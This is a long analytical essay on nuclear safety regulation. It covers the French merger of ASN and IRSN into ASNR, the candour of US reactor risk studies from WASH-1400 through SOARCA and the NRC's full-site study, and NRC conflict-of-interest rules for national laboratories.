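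A single authority is also easier to hold to account, because it cannot blame another body for a poor assessment. The government argued that ASN's duty of transparency would extend to expert work and research. Bernard Doroszczuk, ASN's president until November 2024, expected the merger to help in emergencies, because one crisis centre could handle both ASN's job of informing foreign regulators about an accident and IRSN's job of measuring radiation on the ground. Olivier Dubois, one of the commissioners who make ASNR's decisions, said inspectors could pass what they learned about damaged concrete at a plant directly to ASNR's researchers.

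These are real advantages, but ASN was already solely responsible for its decisions before the merger. It could not blame IRSN for a bad licence, and the public could see when it had gone against IRSN's advice.

### Arguments for keeping two bodies

Opponents mainly feared losing that separate voice, as the deputies Dufour and Rome had in 2023. Laisney still held this view after the merger, and told a hearing on 16 January 2025 that it would have been better to keep a system that had proved itself. Niel, who had run ASN's staff for ten years before moving to IRSN, said every official audit had found that the system worked well.

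Laisney also worried that operators might speak less openly to experts whose colleagues would write the decision. Stéphanie Guénot Bresson, another ASNR commissioner, replied that she and her colleagues had asked operators about mixed teams and that they were not at all worried. Experts and officials already attended the same meetings before complex decisions. This answers Laisney's point about openness, but operators are not the best judges of whether the experts will remain independent.

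Niel gave more detailed warnings about disruption. The merger needed 14 decrees and the transfer of 1,300 contracts, and IRSN had to send 2,500 letters telling its partners that their contracts would have a new holder. The state's accounting system could not process the pay of staff on private-law contracts, so two systems would have to run side by side. With about thirty working days left, Niel told Parliament that he could not guarantee the authority would function properly on 1 January.

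ASN responded by changing little at first. It put the technical departments of both organizations under one management but otherwise left them as they were, and merged mainly support functions such as personnel and communications. Only about thirty people needed new positions. This lowered the risk to current reviews but postponed the harder question of how experts and decision-makers would work together.

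The third concern was research, which took up more of IRSN's work than supporting ASN did. Niel said that many nuclear regulators paid for research but none carried it out, although Japan's regulator does have a research department. He argued that a research institute has to compete and cooperate with others as an equal, whereas an authority gives instructions. Good researchers might not want to work for an authority. Officials at the US Department of Energy, which manages the American national laboratories, had not ruled out questioning the transfer of their agreements with IRSN.

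Commissioners replied that ASNR would keep all of IRSN's research and put a scientific director on its executive committee. Dubois thought a body whose work ran from near-fundamental science to plant inspections would attract researchers. But Abadie acknowledged at the same hearing that research is the easiest spending to cut and so suffers first when budgets shrink.

### Who may assess and who may decide

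Parliament argued over how strictly the law itself should separate expert work from decisions. The Senate had strengthened the separation, but in March 2024 a National Assembly committee adopted *Amendement n° CD332* (Maquet, Vatin and colleagues, 2024), which left the details to the authority's internal rules. The final law requires one person to be responsible for an expert assessment and another for the decision, or for the proposal put to the commissioners. It leaves ASNR to decide how to separate the staff below them.

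The commissioners adopted those rules on 21 January 2025 in ASNR's *Décision n° 2025-DC-005 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2025). A review team receives the application and drafts the decision. If it wants an internal assessment, it sends a written referral to an expert team, which must not include anyone from the review team. The manager who approves the expert opinion must not have taken part in or supervised the review, and must not be likely to sign the decision.

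The separation applies only to a given file. In the pipe-break example, the engineer who calculated 2,230 °F could therefore not help draft the decision on that reactor, but could draft the decision on a different reactor a month later. Laisney objected that people would find it hard to switch between two professional cultures, and asked for separate departments with separate chains of command. Abadie refused, saying that both jobs needed engineers with the same skills and that separate departments would stop them from talking to each other.

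The rules protect an expert from having to both justify a decision and sign it, but much less from pressure from the organization as a whole. Experts and reviewers have the same president and director general, who can influence their careers and budgets. An expert who embarrasses the authority on one file may hope to join a review team on the next.

ASNR can also avoid the separation by not asking for an assessment. The law applies only when a review uses internal experts, and under the rules the review coordinator "may" call on them. ASN could also decide without consulting IRSN, but IRSN had its own management and could raise a problem in public. ASNR's experts can ask for a referral and, if the matter is serious enough, start an assessment themselves after talking to the other managers concerned. ASNR added this right to the rules after staff criticized the first draft, which had repeatedly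 described expert assessments as "orders".

In an emergency, the person responsible for a decision may act before the experts finish, but must tell both teams beforehand. The published opinion should then show whether the experts later reached a different conclusion.

### When the public can read an opinion

The merger changed when expert opinions are published. IRSN's opinions normally became public within a month, whether or not ASN had decided. ASNR publishes an expert opinion at the same time as the decision it supports, unless the commissioners choose to release the opinion earlier.

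Under the old system, an expert opinion delivered on 1 March could have been public by the end of that month, even if the authority did not decide until 1 September. Now the public may have to wait another five months, until the decision has been made. The change largely addresses the complaint by PNC-France, the pro-nuclear association, that early publication put pressure on the regulator. Abadie defended the change as a way of making ASNR's work easier to follow and denied that it would reduce transparency.

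Publishing an opinion with the decision still lets readers compare the two, which is the most important safeguard after a decision is made. But readers cannot use the opinion beforehand. Guénot Bresson told OPECST that ASNR consults the public on each of its decisions. People who comment on a draft without seeing the expert opinion can hardly tell whether the draft follows it. The commissioners may publish an opinion early to help the public take part, so the public's ability to judge drafts depends largely on how often they do.

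The final law is nevertheless firmer on publication than some of its drafts. ANCCLI (2024), the association of the local committees that monitor nuclear sites, complained that the bill left transparency to the authority's internal rules. *Amendement n° CE84*, a later amendment by the bill's rapporteur (Armand, 2024), would still have left the terms of publication to those rules. The final law requires publication, subject to legally protected secrets, normally on the date of the decision.

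ASNR has no deadline for publishing opinions that do not lead to a decision. Its rules provide for publishing them by "suitable arrangements", and several members of OPECST asked for something more precise. Abadie said that ASNR had deliberately left out the timing because changing the rules is complicated. The duty to publish does not cover the longer reports behind the opinions, but according to Dubois, ASNR publishes these for matters of major interest, such as nuclear waste.

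The available counts of opinions are weak evidence of the merger's effect. IRSN sent ASN 239 technical opinions in 2022. For 2024, ASNR's *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (2025) appears to count 179 expert opinions among the 399 documents of all kinds that IRSN delivered to ASN. Dubois put IRSN's usual output at 200 to 300 opinions a year, not all of them meant for publication. ASNR (2025) continued to list its opinions online month by month. If the 2024 figure is comparable, the number had fallen before the merger, so a lower total afterwards would not prove that the merger had silenced experts. The delay between signing an opinion and publishing it would be a better measure.

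In ANCCLI's *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (2026), a joint statement with ASNR and HCTISN, ASNR says it systematically publishes its decisions and expert opinions. HCTISN's president, Christine Noiville, says in the same statement that nuclear transparency is a reality but should be strengthened on many points.

### The ethics committee and the scientific council

The merger also brought into the authority conflicts of interest that a separate IRSN had kept outside it. ASNR may charge for training, certificates and technical services, and it has taken over IRSN's research contracts, some with companies it regulates. The rules therefore bar anyone who signs such a contract from reviewing, assessing or inspecting the company concerned. Managers must also consider conflicts when they divide paid work, research and assessments among their staff, but the rules leave them to decide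 how.

An ethics committee advises staff on these questions and receives reports from whistleblowers. It also examines moves between ASNR and industry, which matter because specialists are scarce and often have to come from the companies ASNR regulates. ASNR's president appoints the members for three years but cannot remove them early without their consent. The committee began work in December 2025, when ASNR had existed for eleven months, according to *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions*, an account of the authority's first year by its director general, Gupta.

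Abadie has a conflict of interest of his own, because he used to head the national agency for radioactive waste. He has promised to stay out of waste decisions, which leaves four commissioners to make them. If they split evenly, the rules require them to postpone the matter.

The law also created a scientific council to evaluate ASNR's research and advise on its strategy. The president appoints its 8 to 15 unpaid members from outside ASNR for five-year terms. The council may raise questions on its own initiative but can only make recommendations. ASNR planned to set it up on 8 June 2026, almost a year and a half after the merger, so it played no part in the first decisions about what research to keep.

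Parliament kept some control as well. ASNR must present its research programmes to OPECST every year, and it had to show OPECST its draft internal rules before adopting them. The Senate added the second requirement, the National Assembly removed it, and a joint committee of both chambers restored it. OPECST held its January 2025 hearing, recorded in *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2025), only because of this requirement.

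### The first two years

ASNR could work from its first day. It had tested its payroll and single crisis centre in advance, and the government had issued the necessary decrees on time. But the state had no 2025 budget when the year began, and under the stopgap rules ASNR did not receive some of the tax revenue that had gone to IRSN. Abadie called the shortfall manageable. Salaries were safe, but money for operations could soon become tight.

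About three quarters of ASNR's staff have private-law contracts, and the rest are mostly civil servants. Unions representing the public-law staff feared that these staff would make up a smaller share of the workforce and asked ASNR to keep the share constant. When ASNR refused, the unions declined to give an opinion on the internal rules. Representatives of the private-law staff approved of ASNR's changes to the draft rules but gave an unfavourable opinion because they thought they had to judge the first draft. IRSN's old collective agreements remain in force until 30 June 2027 at the latest, so many of ASNR's experts do not yet know their long-term working conditions.

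The reorganization of the technical departments has taken longer than planned. In November 2024 Abadie aimed to have a lasting structure by early 2026. ASNR agreed on principles in June 2025 and intended to present a full plan to staff representatives in spring 2026. By May 2026, it expected their opinion that autumn. Gupta also told OPECST that merging the two organizations' digital systems would take until the end of 2029.

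Money has become the more serious problem. ASN had estimated that the new authority would need €158.1 million in its first year for non-pay costs, including operations and investment, and found that the draft budget fell €19.4 million short. In May 2026, Abadie warned OPECST that the government's plans would cut about €30 million over three years from the €135 million that ASNR had for such costs. According to Public Sénat, he said the savings would come from research. ASNR cannot easily reduce its payroll or many of its running costs, so it would have to put off long-term investments such as replacing the irradiators it uses in experiments. It had also lost about twenty posts, some for postdoctoral researchers, though Abadie said this was not his main worry.

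The deputies and senators who defended ASNR's budget most strongly at that hearing opposed the nuclear revival. Laisney said that colleagues who had worked hard for the merger were better placed to speak privately to the government, and invited them to do so before the next budget.

### Which predictions can already be judged

The authority kept working through the change, so Niel's worst fear did not come true. The wider prediction of disruption was more accurate. Support departments had a heavy extra workload in 2025, and ASNR is still reorganizing its technical staff while it reviews the new reactors that the merger was supposed to help with.

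Supporters can point to the pace of those reviews. EDF wants to build two EPR2 reactors, a new version of the Flamanville design, at Penly in Normandy. In ASNR's *S'adapter à un contexte en évolution* (2026), the commissioners write that the technical assessment ended in early 2026 and revealed no serious obstacle, so they could take a position that year. Six months before the first of the relevant ten-yearly inspections, they also set the conditions for running twenty older reactors up to the age of 50. At Gravelines in northern France, where EDF plans two more EPR2s on soft ground, ASNR raised concerns about the foundations and continued its review.

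This work shows that the merger did not stop reviews, but it is not evidence that the merger made them faster. ASN had examined the reactor's main safety options in 2019, and most experts and officials were still in their old departments during the assessment. Joint teams could only speed up reviews after the reorganization.

The prediction about research looks increasingly well founded, though the merger may not be the cause. The state's research grant to IRSN had already shrunk in the decade to 2022, and a government short of money might have cut the institute's funding even if it had stayed separate. ASNR's single budget line at least makes the total easier for Parliament to see. The commissioners had promised to preserve IRSN's research, but within eighteen months their president told Parliament that research would bear the cuts.

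Opponents were also right that the public would usually have to wait longer for expert opinions. It is much harder to tell whether the experts have become more cautious, since any objections they held back would not be recorded. A better test would be a case like Cattenom in 2022, when Niel told Parliament of IRSN's objection before ASN announced its decision. In such a case today, the experts would report within ASNR, and its commissioners would decide whether to make the objection public before the decision.

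## Do commissioned experts report unwelcome results? American risk studies from WASH-1400 to SOARCA

The United States has a much longer record of experts working for the agency they advise than France's new authority does. Since 1972, its nuclear agencies have commissioned five large studies of how reactor accidents could affect the public. Congress, the press and freedom-of-information requests have revealed much of the background to these studies. The agency that paid for each study had a stake in the result, because it either promoted nuclear power or had licensed the plants.

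### WASH-1400

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, that a sudden loss of coolant could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC called the probability of such an accident "exceedingly low" but admitted that nobody knew what it was.

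In 1972 the AEC began a study to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. Its official purpose was to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents. Some AEC officials also hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, according to an NRC history. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study as an AEC consultant, and Saul Levine of the AEC managed it from day to day. About 60 people from the AEC, national and private laboratories, and universities took part, mostly at AEC headquarters. The study cost about $4 million. The NRC inherited the project and published it in October 1975 as WASH-1400.

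The event tree, one of two kinds of diagram the study combined, starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system can work or fail. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, emergency cooling fails in one of every 1,000 breaks, and the containment fails in one of every 100 core melts that follow. The branch on which everything fails then occurs once in 100 million years (1,000 × 1,000 × 100).

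Engineers have rarely seen a whole cooling system fail, so they must estimate that one in 1,000 another way. A fault tree works backwards from the failure to smaller faults for which there are data. In a simple case, cooling fails if both pumps break down, if the power supply fails, or if a worker has left a valve shut. As in the German Risk Study example, two independent pumps may fail together once in 10,000 attempts (0.0001). In this case, the probability is 0.0005 for the power supply fault and 0.0004 for the valve fault. Because any one of the three faults is enough, analysts add these small probabilities to get 0.001, or one in 1,000.

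A consequence model then uses the radioactive release, the weather, the local population and the speed of evacuation to calculate doses, deaths and damage. Engineers now call a risk assessment Level 1 if it stops at core damage, Level 2 if it continues to the release, and Level 3 if it includes the harm to the public, as the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* explains.

The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) made the risk look tiny. It put the chance that a person living near a reactor would die in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion per year. It also estimated that other accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. It said the probabilities might be up to five times too high or too low. A footnote explained that the comparison with other accidents counted only deaths soon after an accident.

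The full study contained much worse figures. The most severe accident it modeled would cause 3,300 early deaths, 45,000 fatal cancers and $14 billion of damage, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*, a critic's account. In 1957, Brookhaven had estimated almost the same number of early deaths. Rasmussen's team had therefore reported unwelcome results, but the graphs comparing nuclear power with other dangers left out the cancers.

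### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. It chose them for their technical expertise and range of views on nuclear safety. Two came from national laboratories, one from the electricity industry's research institute (EPRI), one from the Environmental Protection Agency, and the others from universities.

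Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether WASH-1400's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it understated the possible error. The study had too little data, dealt inadequately with faults that disable several systems at once, and used some statistical methods that were wrong. The reviewers were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little risk as the study claimed. They called the study "inscrutable" because readers could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish, and found that its summary described the study's contents poorly.

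They nevertheless praised event trees and fault trees and urged the NRC to use them more. Operating experience alone could put an upper limit on how often core melts occur. One member, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, doubted that such methods could ever show with high confidence that the actual rate was much lower than that limit.

The reviewers also criticized the NRC's priorities, because its rules and research did not reflect WASH-1400's finding that small leaks, operating disturbances and human errors contributed substantially to the risk. In March 1979, half a year after the review, an operating disturbance at Three Mile Island led to a small loss of coolant, which operators made worse by misreading it.

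By then the NRC had accepted the review. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January, it withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review of WASH-1400 had been inadequate. It no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. In 1975 it had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* pointed out that the reversal came at an awkward time, because the Carter administration was trying to promote nuclear power and speed up approvals.

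The NRC also told its staff to send the review to every known recipient of WASH-1400 and to stop distributing the study without it. Staff could use the probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. However, the NRC told a correspondent that year that it had not disowned the whole study.

Lewis wrote that the commissioners had encouraged his group to speak plainly and had never tried to influence it. One reviewer, Robert Budnitz, became deputy director of the NRC's research office in August 1978, a month before the group delivered its report. The report was severe, even though a reviewer who is about to join the agency may be tempted to go easy on it.

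Defenders of nuclear power challenged only part of it. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that WASH-1400 had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The study almost certainly understated its uncertainty, since analysts on opposite sides of the dispute agreed that it did.

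A contractor's study of operating experience, released by the NRC in June 1982, offered another check. It reviewed 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979, identified 169 events that could have led towards severe core damage, and judged 52 of them significant. It ranked Three Mile Island first and the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant second, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. The fire's ranking supported the Lewis group's doubts about how WASH-1400 had treated fires.

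### The Sandia siting study

The NRC commissioned the next study to help it write rules on where companies could build reactors. In *Technical Guidance for Siting Criteria Development* (Aldrich, Sprung and colleagues, 1982), Sandia National Laboratories used its CRAC2 code to calculate the consequences of accidents at 91 US sites. Sandia used each site's population and the available weather data, but assumed the same 1,120-megawatt reactor at every site.

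NRC staff prescribed five releases of radioactive material. Only the largest caused many early deaths in the calculations. In that release, the core melted, every safety system failed and the containment broke open. The code modeled it under many weather conditions, and the peak values came from the worst of them, such as rain that washed radioactive material out of the air over a city. In 1981 Sandia gave the NRC the raw results on microfiche, but it left the peak values out of its draft report.

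The public learned of the CRAC-2 figures on 1 November 1982, when Congress and the Washington Post published them, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Figures From The CRAC-2 Report*. The Post had compiled its table from the raw output. Science News' headline, *Markey Elects to Release Reactor Risks* (1982), credited the release to Congressman Edward Markey.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Comments on Washington Post / Wire Service Reports*, a 1982 letter to the NRC's chairman, objected that the peak values had no practical significance. It put the chance of the largest release at one in 100,000 per year of operation, and the chance that the worst weather would coincide with it at one in 10,000. A given plant would therefore suffer such a disaster about once in a billion years.

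The multiplication is correct, but the first factor deserves less trust than the second. Weather records support the second, while the first is the kind of estimate whose errors the Lewis group had found "greatly understated".

Sandia was more clearly right about the cost of an accident. The Post had reported that the worst accident at Indian Point 3, near New York City, would cost about $300 billion. Sandia explained that this was a scaled figure, which readers had to multiply by the annual frequency of the release to get the expected cost over the plant's remaining 34 years. At a frequency of one in 100,000, the expected cost is $3 million. If Sandia did not discount future costs, a single accident would cost roughly $9 billion on average ($3 million × 100,000 ÷ 34).

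Sandia also thought that the prescribed release might be at least ten times too large, and that a release a tenth the size would cut the average number of early deaths by a factor of at least 100. Critics argued that the estimates were too low. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, wrote that "peak" did not necessarily mean the worst case and that an accident could spread to the spent fuel pools.

Sandia explained why it had left out the peak values in a letter meant to help the NRC's chairman prepare his response. It said the decision was based on its technical judgement, and nothing in the letter suggests that the NRC asked for the omission. But Sandia could have printed each value next to its probability. Instead, the public first saw the worst figures without their probabilities, eleven days before Sandia's letter. The NRC then put about 450 microfiche of the raw results in its public document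 room. It also circulated a notice, to be filed with them, that described the output as preliminary and not part of the report's documentation.

### NUREG-1150

The NRC's research office examined five plants for its next full risk study, with Sandia as a main contractor. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, covers internal faults at all five plants but external hazards, such as earthquakes, at only two.

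Many of the most important questions, such as whether a containment would survive a burst of hydrogen, had no firm experimental answer. WASH-1400's analysts had often settled such questions themselves. For NUREG-1150, the NRC asked panels of specialists to study the evidence and then give their own probabilities. Suppose three experts put the chance of containment failure at 1, 5 and 30 per cent. The average is 12 per cent, but the average alone doesn't show how much they disagree. NUREG-1150 therefore included a comprehensive uncertainty analysis, which carries such differences through to the final result. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the NRC developed this process in response to the Lewis group's criticisms of WASH-1400 and a later committee's criticisms of the first NUREG-1150 draft.

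That draft appeared in February 1987. Three independent groups and the NRC's standing Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed it. The NRC then substantially changed the analysis and, because the first draft had drawn so much criticism, issued the new version in June 1989 as a second draft.

Herbert Kouts, who had been a member of the Lewis group and had led one of the reviews of the first draft, chaired an international committee that reviewed the second. The NRC asked the committee, among other things, whether the second draft had properly dealt with comments on the first. This question addressed a failing of WASH-1400, whose staff had ignored or evaded some valid criticism. *Special committee review of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's severe accident risks report* lists institutions including GRS, the Swedish regulator, Argonne National Laboratory and two American universities.

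The final report came out in December 1990, almost four years after the first draft. The NRC included in it summaries of the comments on both drafts and its replies, so readers could see which objections the staff had accepted. The reviewers came from a fairly small professional circle, as Kouts's repeated role shows, but they had delayed the report and changed its analysis.

The NRC then stopped commissioning such studies for two decades. According to a 2011 NRC staff paper, for decisions about particular plants the agency instead compared the results of less extensive assessments with simpler targets, such as core damage frequency.

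### SOARCA and the safety goal

The NRC's next major study was the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA). According to the NRC, a major motive was to address "conservative aspects" of earlier analyses, meaning assumptions that made accidents look worse. In a brochure, the NRC says it also aimed to explain severe accidents to the public. NRC staff and Sandia used the codes MELCOR and MACCS to study selected accidents at two plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia.

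SOARCA calculated the yearly risk from an accident by multiplying the frequency of core damage by the conditional risk, the chance that a nearby resident would die if the accident happened. In round numbers, if a long loss of power melts the core once in 300,000 years and then gives the average person within ten miles a one in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer, the risk is one in 3 billion a year.

The NRC's safety goal allows a nuclear plant to add at most 0.1 per cent to the cancer risk of people living nearby. About two Americans in 1,000 die of cancer each year, so the limit is about two in a million, or one in 500,000. In the example, the risk is 6,000 times lower. World Nuclear News' *Low risk from major accident consequences* reported that the accidents selected for SOARCA also had a cancer risk thousands of times below the goal. The NRC also found that "essentially no early fatalities"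 would occur, even if emergency measures failed.

However, the goal covers all accidents at a plant together, and SOARCA examined only a few. The NRC stated that these were selected scenarios, but a reader who sees "thousands of times lower" can easily mistake that for the safety margin of the whole plant.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, thought the NRC had designed the study to reassure. In 2006 he asked for the plan that set the study's limits. The NRC refused because it considered some of the plan's contents pre-decisional, security-related or otherwise sensitive. Lyman reports in *Panic on the 18th Floor?* (2011) that Gregory Jaczko had also called for the plan's release, first as a commissioner and later as chairman.

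At a meeting in 2007, members of the NRC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also questioned the choice of scenarios and the treatment of human error. NRC staff agreed that a more comprehensive analysis "would certainly be desirable" but said it went well beyond the scope the commissioners had set. The preliminary results for a long blackout at Peach Bottom were 25 fatal cancers and no early deaths, even without newer emergency measures. The 1982 study had found 2,700 fatal cancers and 92 early deaths. Lyman objected that the NRC had not released the details that would explain the difference.

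The NRC had a partial answer by the time of the final report. In a draft, it ran the large release from the 1982 study through SOARCA's consequence model to allow a direct comparison. Readers could then see how much of the improvement came from a smaller release, but they still had to accept the reasons for making it smaller.

The most serious allegation concerns emails from February 2011. A staff member in a commissioner's office had heard that the research office now expected 120 early deaths from one or more of the accidents. He told the commissioner that "any number above zero for acute radiation syndrome effects would be suspect", partly because the Chernobyl accident had killed fewer people that way. Lyman replied that the comparison was wrong because SOARCA counted only residents, while Chernobyl's early victims were on site. The fire at Chernobyl had also carried much of the radioactive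 material high into the air, away from people nearby.

The final report again gave essentially zero. The released emails do not show whether the research office had found a mistake in the higher number or had given in to pressure. The staff member had good reason to check a result that changed suddenly, but he had decided which answer was suspect before he knew how the analysts had reached it. Electricity Forum's *Officials doubt nuclear safety plans* describes a related dispute over whether NRC analysts privately doubted that plants could cope with a disaster like Fukushima. It reports that an NRC spokesman said the critics had misread a discussion between two departments.

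SOARCA was nearly finished when the Fukushima accident happened. In a statement carried by Common Dreams (2011), the Union of Concerned Scientists said SOARCA had studied almost the same situation at Peach Bottom, a long blackout in which the batteries ran out. It also said the NRC was withholding nearly all the documents. The NRC published a draft for comment, held meetings near both plants in February 2012 and issued the final report later that year, with an appendix on Fukushima.

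Lyman continued to question the finding of no early deaths. In January 2014 he told the commissioners that staff had "trumpeted" it, and he used SOARCA to argue that a new study of spent fuel was incomplete without an uncertainty analysis. The NRC replied in writing the following month.

### The full-site study

In September 2011, six months after Fukushima, the commissioners ordered a Level 3 study of a whole site, including two reactors, their spent fuel pools and the dry storage casks. This time NRC staff did most of the work themselves. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) lists only current and former NRC employees as authors for the part on combined risks. A plant that the NRC has not named volunteered the data, which describe the plant as it was in 2012.

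The drafts came out between April 2022 and September 2025, according to the NRC's *Master List of L3PRA Project Public Reports (Drafts for Comment)*. The table compares the main results from Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, with the safety goal's limit of about two in a million.

| Accidents covered | Yearly risk of fatal cancer within ten miles, per 100 million people | Share of the limit |
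|---|---|---|
| One reactor at power, internal faults and floods | 2.5 | 1.3% |
| One reactor at power, also fires, earthquakes and high winds | 6.4 | 3.2% |
| One reactor at low power or shut down, internal faults only | 1.4 | 0.7% |
| Spent fuel pools, all hazards | 0.063 | 0.03% |
| Both reactors and the pools together, after one class of large earthquake | 0.0056 | 0.003% |

For one reactor at power, the total still meets the goal comfortably, at about thirty times below the limit. SOARCA's selected accidents were thousands of times below it. The choice of scenarios cannot explain the whole gap, because the plants and methods also differ, but SOARCA's margin was clearly a poor guide to the margin of a complete plant.

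The results also help to judge earlier complaints about omissions. Fires, earthquakes and high winds more than double the risk from a reactor at power, which supports the Lewis group's doubts. Accidents during shutdown, which earlier NRC studies had not covered, add more than half as much risk as internal faults and floods at power. The spent fuel pools at this plant add risk equal to only about 1 per cent of the reactor's, far less than critics might have expected.

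Other complaints remain open. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that risk studies assume workers make fewer mistakes than they do, and leave out ageing equipment and reactor vessel failure. The Lewis group had pointed out that WASH-1400 erred in the other direction by giving operators no credit for improvising, as they had during the Browns Ferry fire.

The least welcome number was the staff's estimate that, with all hazards included, one reactor at power would have a release about once in 6,000 years of operation. Core damage must be at least as frequent, because it precedes such a release. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is once in 10,000 years, according to EPRI. Newer pump seals and portable emergency equipment bring the estimate down to about the benchmark. Cooper and colleagues published these frequencies but did not compare them with the benchmark. In its 2022 overview of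 internal faults and floods, the NRC had instead emphasized the "substantial margin" to its health objectives.

The staff studied one earthquake scenario in which both reactors and the pools released radioactive material. In its most frequent variant, the accident would happen once in 87 million years and give people nearby a 1.7 in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer. Together, these figures give a risk of about two in 100 billion a year. The last row of the table is the sum of eight such variants. The staff did not calculate the combined risk of the whole site. They said it would bring no new insights and that they lacked some of the inputs, such as those for accidents involving only one reactor and the pools.

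By July 2026 every part was available as a draft, but the staff still planned a summary report. Given what happened to WASH-1400, outside reviewers should read that summary as closely as they read the calculations.

### What protected candour

Analysts produced unwelcome numbers whether they worked at AEC headquarters, at Sandia or on the NRC's staff. There is little evidence that moving them elsewhere would by itself have made them more candid. The agency exerted its influence more by choosing what they studied and how to present the results. This did not always make nuclear power look safer. NRC staff prescribed a release for the siting rules that probably exaggerated the danger, though the agency later set out to remove exaggeration in SOARCA.

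Outside review worked best when reviewers could examine everything, including the summary. The Lewis group could do this, and Udall's interest made its report hard for the NRC to ignore. The advisers who questioned SOARCA could challenge its scope, but only after the commissioners had set it. Reviewers who arrive that late can improve the calculations but cannot add an accident that the study left out.

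Publishing a study's methods helped only if outsiders could follow them. WASH-1400 was public but so hard to follow that many attempts at peer review failed. NUREG-1150 was much better, because critics could compare their objections with the staff's replies. The NRC kept the plan for SOARCA from its critics during the years when they might still have persuaded the agency to change it.

Rival analysts made it harder to dismiss a criticism as partisan, especially when industry consultants and the Lewis group found the same fault. Leaks and information requests were less dependable. They revealed the siting study's peak values and the email about 120 deaths, but not how probable those peak values were or what became of the email.

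## Can laboratories advise a regulator while working for those it regulates?

In the American risk studies, most of the pressure on the analysts came from the agency that had ordered the work. The national laboratories also work for their main owner, the Department of Energy (DOE), which sometimes needs an NRC licence for its own facilities, and some work for the nuclear industry. US law calls this an organizational conflict of interest, meaning that an adviser's other work or ties may keep its advice from being impartial. The NRC may still use such an adviser, but it must first look for the conflict and justify going ahead.

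### Section 170A

Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1978, covers contracts and other arrangements for research, evaluation and technical support. According to *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (Callan, 1998), anyone who wants the work must first tell the NRC about all activities and relationships that could affect their advice. The NRC then decides whether a conflict is likely. If so, it may proceed only if it concludes that doing so is in the best interest of the United States.

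NRC (2017) sets out the details for DOE laboratories in Management Directive 11.7. A laboratory must review its current and planned work, and usually its work over the past five years, and disclose anything in the same technical area as the NRC's task. Under standard terms issued by the NRC (2012), it signs a statement that either lists such relationships or denies knowing of any. If it lists some, it must answer five more questions:

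1. Does it advise a company regulated by the NRC in the same technical area?
2. Does it advise such a company on the same matter, such as a particular licence amendment?
3. Would it have to evaluate its own products, or has it helped to develop or market someone else's?
4. Does it have any other role that might bias its judgement?
5. Is it working, or seeking work, at a site where it does similar work for the NRC?

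The NRC official in charge has to check the answers against other sources, such as the laboratory's publications and what colleagues hear at professional meetings. According to the directive, this is harder than in a competition, where rival bidders help expose each other's conflicts.

The NRC decides whether a conflict exists by applying the "ultimate test" in its acquisition rules, which is whether the work might put the contractor in a position where its judgement may be biased, or give it an unfair competitive advantage. A contractor's reputation for resisting temptation does not count in its favour. According to Callan, the NRC wrote these rules for commercial contracts, but the staff also used them for DOE laboratories because the agency had no separate rules for laboratories.

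NRC's *Organizational Conflicts of Interest*, the relevant part of those rules, includes examples in which the size of the contracts matters. In one, a company nearing the end of a $5 million analysis of a plant for the NRC may bid for a $100,000 contract to move spent fuel for the plant's utility, because the job is small and in a different technical area. In another, a company with a $100 million contract to install turbines at a plant would not normally get a $75,000 NRC inspection job there, even one unrelated to the turbines, because the company would have a strong financial reason not to upset the utility.

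When the NRC finds a conflict at a laboratory, it can ask the laboratory to give up the other work or move it elsewhere, or it can send its own project to another laboratory. If none of this works, the office that wants the work may request a waiver, a formal decision to use an adviser despite a known conflict. The acquisition rules allow a waiver only if the work is vital, nobody without a conflict can do it satisfactorily, and the NRC can neutralize the conflict, for example through an independent peer review. The NRC's lawyers and contracting officials must agree before the request goes to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff manager, for a decision. The NRC puts the papers for approved waivers in its public records.

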